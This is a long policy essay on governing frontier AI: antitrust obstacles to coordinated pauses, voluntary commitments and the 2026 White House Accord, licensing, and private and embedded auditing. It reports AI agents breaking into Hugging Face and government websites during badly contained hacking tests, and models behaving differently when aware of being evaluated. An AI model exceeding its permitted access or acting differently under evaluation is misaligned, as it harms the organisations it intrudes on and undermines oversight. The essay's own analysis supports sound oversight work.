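His evidence that rules don't slow developers much is more mixed. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. So China is not the unregulated rival that American companies sometimes describe. But its rules mainly concern content and security, and Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. The rules therefore don't show that Beijing would accept a slowdown to prevent loss of control over AI.

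Most of Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. British financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market faster. These cases show that a well-run regulator can be quick, but the start-ups chose to take part and may have been better companies to begin with. In one survey that Abiri presents as early evidence about AI, investors answered questions about digital assets. He also concedes that bad rules can do real damage, as when the Dodd-Frank banking law raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

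On security, Abiri argues that a country that races without safeguards creates dangerous capabilities that its enemies will soon have too. A model that can help design a biological weapon threatens the country that built it once someone steals or copies the model. And if the model escapes human control, it matters little which country built it.

The best reply to Abiri is that even a temporary lead can be decisive. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Six months is enough time to repair software flaws before a rival has a model that can find them. If AI becomes able to improve itself, a small lead at that moment could also grow. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His own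 evidence also partly supports Sacks, because a short lead is easier to lose.

The main question is therefore whether leads grow or shrink. If they shrink, the United States loses little by regulating, since it could catch up with China as easily as China has caught up with it. If they grow, falling behind at the wrong time could be permanent. But loss of control is also most likely during rapid self-improvement, so a founder who expects rapid self-improvement has more reason to want tested safeguards in place before it starts. The reply is a good argument for protecting the lead and for writing rules that cause little delay, but a weak one for having no rules, because a lead can make AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it.

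### Why the companies can't simply agree

If both companies would be better off holding back, they could try to agree to do so, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety.

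When a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts are more lenient and weigh its benefits against its harms. Holland & Knight advises companies to invest together in safety research while each decides its own timetable. This is legally safer, but it omits the mutual promise that would solve the two-company game.

Lawyers disagree about how great the legal risk is. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown instead of shared safety protocols. Shared standards can also create legal risk. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines the equivalent of about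 a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better than the law required.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, hire a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause, or obey a law that requires one. The paper identifies competition law as a major obstacle, most obviously to the agreement and the common auditor. It is least of an obstacle to the legal requirement, because the companies would not be making an agreement with each other.

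The legal position was especially unclear in 2026. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and regulators had not replaced them by July 2026. Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and in June 2026 Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

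In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A broad exemption is a much larger favour than a waiver for conversations and deserves more suspicion.

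Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That policy covers technical warnings but does not clearly protect an agreement about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

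Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. An exemption would let the leading companies set the terms of their own restraint, and they could use it to save money or protect their market positions. A law could also favour them, but legislators would have to write it in public, and it would bind companies that had refused to join.

In September 2026 four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them, claiming that the leaders' public replies to Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The claim may fail, because public statements of support are not obviously an agreement. But the subscribers do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress to regulate them all. So even on their view of the law, Amodei may ask Congress to impose the same slowdown that he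 may not arrange with Altman. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that by November he was asking for such a law, arguing that only a law could make every company comply.

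## Have voluntary commitments worked?

The largest AI companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments, but mostly the ones that were easy to keep, and two companies have loosened promises that might have made them stop. Companies don't need an antitrust waiver to make voluntary commitments, because each company makes them to the public or a government rather than to its rivals. Presidents Joe Biden, in 2023, and Donald Trump, in 2026, both relied on such commitments.

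### Why promise instead of legislate?

Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. Seven companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023 and agreed to start immediately, while Congress had still not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk by the end of November 2026. Companies can also revise a commitment as soon as it proves badly targeted, whereas California would have needed a new bill to correct the cost threshold in SB 1047.

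Developers also know things that officials don't, because the people who write a company's safety policy have used its unreleased models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and use one approach in several countries.

Voluntary commitments can also provide a model for laws. Several developers wrote safety frameworks on their own initiative, and California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to publish and follow one. Legislators could copy a practice that companies had already shown to be workable. But SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

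The same flexibility makes promises easy to escape. Wang and colleagues point out that without a penalty, a company can refuse to join, join and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways outsiders can't check. The public may then believe that somebody has dealt with the problem.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

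1. Test models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders (known as red-teaming).
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Mark AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them.
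6. Publish what their models can do, where they fail, and how they performed in safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on major problems such as climate change and disease, and help people to understand it.

The first three matter most for AI catastrophe. The testing was supposed to cover biological, chemical and nuclear threats, hacking, and a model's control over other systems. But the companies promised only to run tests, not to withhold a model that did badly.

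The July version also had a gap, because it applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. A company slightly behind the leaders had therefore promised nothing about its next model. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best.

The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept their commitments or to tell the public what they had done. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI because the companies had promised to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

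### Did the companies keep them?

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the 117 on which they disagreed.

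The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nvidia scored 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The results for single indicators are more revealing than the totals:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
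| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports what people should not use them for | 15 |
| Shares information on risks with other companies | 9 |
| Tests for every kind of risk that the commitments name | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Has a programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1 (Anthropic) |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helped advertise them. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or let outsiders see their private work.

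Protection of model weights had the worst results. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher number can't be right. The five companies that scored above zero each met at most two of the commitment's three indicators, so the average can't be more than 20.8%.

This is a poor result on an important commitment, because a company can't control a dangerous model after somebody has stolen it. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Some of the eleven probably had better protection than their scores suggest. Still, they didn't have to stay completely silent, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three indicators.

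Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no images or sound got credit for marking them, which helped raise that commitment's average to 92%. The researchers also gave points for any constructive step, even if the company did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

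The totals are also a poor measure of how well companies guard against catastrophe. Supporting AI education counts for as much as limiting access to model weights, so a company could score well while neglecting the commitments relevant to extinction.

The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%, though both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, that group's high scores partly reflect what the companies would have done anyway. To find out, we would need to compare them with similar companies that signed nothing, but there were hardly any.

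### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds.

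The signatories included most of the American frontier developers and companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A voluntary promise can therefore cover foreign rivals that an American law can't, which is an advantage because technology leaders often cite China as a reason not to regulate.

But each company chose its own thresholds and decided when it had crossed them. Companies were supposed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved, but they could keep commercially sensitive details private. No outside body could rule that a threshold was too high or that a company had ignored it.

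Some companies had frameworks before the summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Under both, a company was supposed to wait if its safeguards weren't ready for a dangerous model.

Waiting is the only part of a voluntary framework that makes a company lose time to a competitor, so the framework's value depends heavily on whether the company would really wait.

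### How competition changed the promises

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everybody, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. As conditions, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that adjusting did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

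The reasoning is good for some dangers. If a terrorist can already get weapon instructions from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to give them. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that might escape human control is an additional danger even if a competitor has already released one. The conditions would help here if OpenAI applied them strictly, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

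Anthropic made a larger change when it dropped its pledge to pause training if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

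The two-company game supports this reasoning for a company acting alone. Withdrawing the promise openly was also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. But the remaining condition might rarely apply, unless the few months that usually separate the American companies count as a significant lead.

The original pledge was also easy for Anthropic to make, because its models in 2023 were nowhere near the most serious thresholds. By 2026 they were much closer, and competition was intense. A promise that a company drops under those conditions offers little protection against catastrophe, because that is when people would need it.

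Both companies may have been sincere. A leader who wanted to pause in 2023 could later conclude that pausing alone would do no good. But someone who gives this reason can't reasonably cite his company's policy as a substitute for a rule that binds everyone.

### Accidents and pauses in 2026

Security incidents in 2026 were a harder test of voluntary commitments than any questionnaire. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three American federal agencies and tried to access an Australian government site. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three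 organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

The companies kept their 2023 promise to test their models for hacking ability, but they did not contain the models during the tests. None of the voluntary commitments had assigned an outsider to inspect the test environment first.

OpenAI was also slow to discover its agents' probable role in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but by its own account OpenAI did not discover this role until 20 July. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, so a good record of published commitments did not guarantee that it could see what its systems were doing. To its credit, OpenAI then published a detailed technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

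The companies also held back to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and stopped more of its work in September after another incident. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met its safety standards in internal testing. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes Altman as saying the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

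No law forced the companies to do any of this, and a frontier developer loses ground when it stops training, even for two weeks. These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. Anthropic even paused some work after dropping its general pledge to pause.

There are three reasons not to conclude too much from these cases. First, the companies mostly stopped after something had gone wrong. A pause after a break-in can prevent the next one, but nobody could improve the safeguards after an extinction. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before release, as a company safety framework is supposed to do.

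Caution was also partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. A company whose product breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The cancelled release is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would hold back a model whose dangers its customers never notice.

The third is that the companies faced the threat of legislation. By September, senators from both parties were drafting bills. AI companies may have responded to that threat as the chemical polluters in Maxwell and colleagues' study did. If so, the threat was partly responsible for the pauses, and we should expect fewer pauses if it goes away.

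### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI cancelled its release, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

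It is a one-page document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires controls to stop models from hacking into systems.
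2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, when a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

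The Accord is an important improvement on the 2023 commitments because the companies agreed that outsiders would check whether their safeguards work, and named a part of each company that must respond. Competent outsiders with enough access might have caught the weak test environments of that summer.

But the company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. A company could hire a lenient firm and ask it narrow questions. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires its findings to be published. Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and let the public verify compliance. The Accord fits its companies reasonably well, since it is aimed at those that train and deploy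 frontier models, but it does little to let the public verify compliance.

An independent board committee is also a weaker check than it sounds. Directors normally answer to shareholders, and even OpenAI's non-profit board, which dismissed Altman in 2023, could not prevent his return. Some signatories had already promised more than the Accord contains. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had said they would accept embedded evaluators.

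The Accord was also lighter than the administration's own policy of three months earlier. In June, Trump signed an order suggesting that companies give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before release, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. That review was also voluntary, but officials would have seen the models. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the September agreement as an apparent step in the other direction.

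### A first step, or a substitute for law?

The signatories mainly defend the Accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The text allows for later legislation: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, also saw the meeting as a way of "getting the process started", and thought the industry's own rules might lead to some kind of certification.

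That is a reasonable hope, and SB 53 shows that it can happen. But the clause specifies no date or event that would lead to a law. A company that wanted to delay legislation indefinitely could sign the Accord as easily as one that wanted legislation next year. OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory national rules earlier that month, and Amodei had argued for binding tests, so the Accord fell short of what they said they wanted. Signing it was consistent with those requests but wasn't evidence of their sincerity, because it required little of them.

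Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, made the sharpest criticism when he asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and Anthropic was aiming for one as early as November. According to The New Indian Express, the company had warned investors in its prospectus of potential existential risks to humanity. Such a warning may be sincere, but it also protects a company from later claims that it hid the danger, and it doesn't remove the pressure to grow.

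The day after the signing, Republican senator Josh Hawley said no to letting AI companies write their own regulations and to an antitrust exemption, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted companies to pay for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly. Before the text came out, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had said the meeting would be "an utter failure" unless it produced real guardrails.

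On the day of the signing, the Senate also had a chance to make outside review compulsory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call describes the main provisions:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls that it could enforce.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
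- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked Warner's AI safety bill. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill did not yet have a number. The Senate did not vote on mandatory review, so we can't tell how many senators would have supported the bill.

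Cruz thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and he warned about competition with China. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a different bill about catastrophic risk.

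The objection about concentrated power is fair, and an amendment that let companies appeal to a court might answer much of it. The alternative bill would answer it better, if it appeared. But that morning Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

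The Accord may have helped to stop the law. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, an industry offers just enough protection that campaigning for legislation isn't worth the trouble. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, behaved roughly as the model predicts. After the White House lunch, he praised the companies' "statement of principles" without committing to any legislation.

But the Accord probably did not cause Warner's defeat. Cruz objected earlier in the day, before the White House released the text, and the wider talks had already stalled. Senators had also blocked a weaker bill two weeks before. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican, had asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, which would have required developers to build an emergency off switch into advanced models.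 The companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement was so broad it might affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

Congress had its own reasons for not acting, and the Accord gave congressional leaders another one to cite. The quality of the promises therefore matters more, because for the time being they were most of what the federal government had to rely on.

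### What has happened since

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they planned to introduce their internal controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

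The dates make the Accord more useful than it was in September, because the public can now see whether a company is late. But the Accord required little at first. More than two months after the signing, the companies were still agreeing on when to hire the auditors, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish an assessment.

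## What do narrow licensing and private auditing offer instead?

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. Narrow licensing and private auditing could strengthen outside checks without a general AI regulator. The state's role in each is very different, because a licensing agency can stop a product, while California's new audit laws mostly have officials vet and register auditors. A founder who distrusts officials should be able to accept at least one of these mechanisms, and which one depends on what he thinks officials would do wrong.

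### Licensing only the most capable models

In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing system with three parts:

1. A new agency would license "any effort" to build AI above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. The agency would define safety tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model had met the standards.

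Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, run a preliminary test of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI had no legal duty to allow the test or to act on the result, but a licensing law would have imposed both duties.

Licensing requires more of the state than any of the other middle positions. The agency needs staff who can design tests, judge the results and defend their decisions in court, and legislators have to let it stop a company's most valuable product. But the agency's remit is narrow, so a hospital that uses a chatbot or a start-up with a small model would never have to deal with it.

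### Where to draw the line

The easiest threshold to apply is the amount of computation used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the 10²⁶ threshold in both Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

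A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and officials can apply the rule without knowing whether the model is dangerous. But the number soon becomes outdated. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* estimates that algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year. If so, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations this year will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, far below the threshold. SB 53 at least counts the computation in later stages of training, so it is more likely to cover the "reasoning" models that some earlier thresholds missed.

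The alternative is to measure what a model can do, which is what we care about. But a developer learns the result only after training the model, when someone could already steal it. Somebody also has to test the models of companies that say they don't need a licence. The tests may also mislead. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being evaluated.

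Amodei's 2026 proposal sensibly uses computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to block. A rough computation threshold does little harm if crossing it leads only to a test.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because developers now change their models almost every week and future models may keep learning after release. A rule for companies can also cover what they do before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a licence to release models would not have prevented it. Illinois legislators took a similar approach in SB 315, passed in 2026, which covers developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. But a new laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue could build a dangerous model and still fall below that threshold.

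All these thresholds exempt small firms, but they can also protect large ones, because a small firm that wants to compete with the leaders eventually has to cross them. Suppose each firm needs only one licence, which takes nine months to get, and the leaders already have theirs. A challenger's model will be nine months old when it goes on sale, while its rivals have kept improving theirs. If every new model needs its own licence, the leaders have to wait too and lose most of their advantage. Altman's phrase "any effort" could mean either system.

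### Testing without a veto

By June 2026, Altman wanted government testing of AI without a licensing requirement. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he asked Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. According to people familiar with his message, he also urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before release.

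Testing and approval differ only when a model does badly. Suppose government scientists find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If they can only test it, they tell the company, which decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. If the company needs their approval, it can't legally release the model until it fixes the problem or wins in court. A veto matters only when the company and the scientists disagree about what to do, which is the main situation people want a safety law for.

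There are good arguments for having the government test models without the power to block them. The government would pay for the expertise its officials lack, and a mistaken scientist couldn't keep a useful model off the market. Officials also couldn't punish a company by vetoing its model. Developers would still face some pressure, since one that ignored a government warning would be in a weak position if victims later sued.

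Amodei asked for more in the same month. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis of an auditing bill, quotes his view that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed". But nobody can reverse a release once people have downloaded the model.

### Private regulators

Ball would have the government choose the inspectors and leave the inspecting to them. His design works like this:

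1. A law allows the government to authorise private bodies to oversee frontier developers, and makes it responsible for supervising them.
2. The bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.
3. A developer can choose one of them or stay out altogether.
4. If the body certifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer gets protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models. It can still face claims under consumer protection and civil rights law.

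Private auditing requires much less technical knowledge from the state than licensing does, because private bodies write the standards. But developers will join only if they fear being sued. A reckless company that expects to win its cases, or to go bankrupt before it pays, has little reason to accept inspection. The legal protection that developers get for joining also covers misuse by customers, not a model that escapes control by itself. The private bodies could set standards for loss of control too, but a developer that cared only about that risk would gain no legal protection by joining.

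Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a compulsory version of private auditing called regulatory markets. The government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators that can produce them, and requires each covered company to hire one. Companies can switch regulators. If a regulator's clients fall short of those results, the government can withdraw the regulator's licence.

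Judging regulators by results works best for harms that happen often. Officials could compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. But strict and careless regulators of frontier AI would look equally successful at preventing extinction until the first failure. Officials would have to count warning signs instead, such as escapes from test environments, and would need technical knowledge to decide which signs matter.

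A draft federal bill from June 2026 resembles a regulatory market. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have a federal centre license private verification bodies. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year and show it unredacted records. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General.

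### Will auditors compete to be lenient?

A developer that can choose its auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. Suppose an auditor has four clients that pay the same fee, and one of them deserves to fail. If the auditor fails that client, it loses one fee and keeps three. If it passes the client, it keeps all four fees unless the government finds out and shuts the auditor down. Honesty is more profitable only if the government catches more than a quarter of lenient audits, or more than 1/*n* of them when the auditor has *n* equal clients.

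This is a serious problem for frontier AI because there are so few clients. If three auditors shared the six signatories of the Accord equally, the government would have to catch more than half of all lenient audits. An auditor with a single client has no financial reason to be strict. The calculation assumes that auditors care only about fees, which is unfair to the non-profits that do much of this work now. But a law that makes audits compulsory would attract firms motivated by profit.

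One remedy is to change who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 suggests government funding or a common pool, so that they don't depend on any one developer. It also says evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should be largely free to publish their concerns, though the developer would still engage them.

A stronger remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports that a factory met the pollution limit fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder in AI, because smoke is much easier to measure than whether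 a model might deceive its developer. But random assignment would work the same way, and it doesn't require officials to understand the models.

### What California enacted

In September 2026 California adopted two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, which began as something close to Ball's design. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, the 2025 version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms to audit developers and certify models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* adds that certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits.

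By July 2026 the bill instead had a seven-member commission that would set safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI, from healthcare to cybersecurity. The final law has neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits. The enacted text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains these main provisions:

- By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them.
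- These organisations can charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- They must report each year on their own methods and any changes in their funding. They don't have to report what they found at any developer.
- No developer has to hire one.
- If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the agency's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

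AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only people on a state register will be able to sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't assess its own work, or assign an audit to someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. It must tell the client about any gaps in the access it received. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

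An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client later has a reason to be lenient.

The laws' main weakness is that they create qualified auditors but don't require frontier developers to use them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that the state had never required independent AI audits by law, although an early version of SB 53 would have. Illinois's SB 315 does require annual audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

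Still, the California laws weaken one objection to compulsory audits. Business groups had complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common standards, but they will need a different objection once the state has a register and published criteria. The cost to the state is unlikely to be a good one. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the legislation would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

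### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can notice problems that nobody thought to mention to an ordinary auditor, who sees only what the company decides to show. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms are quite different:

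| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material about agreed claims, models and periods |
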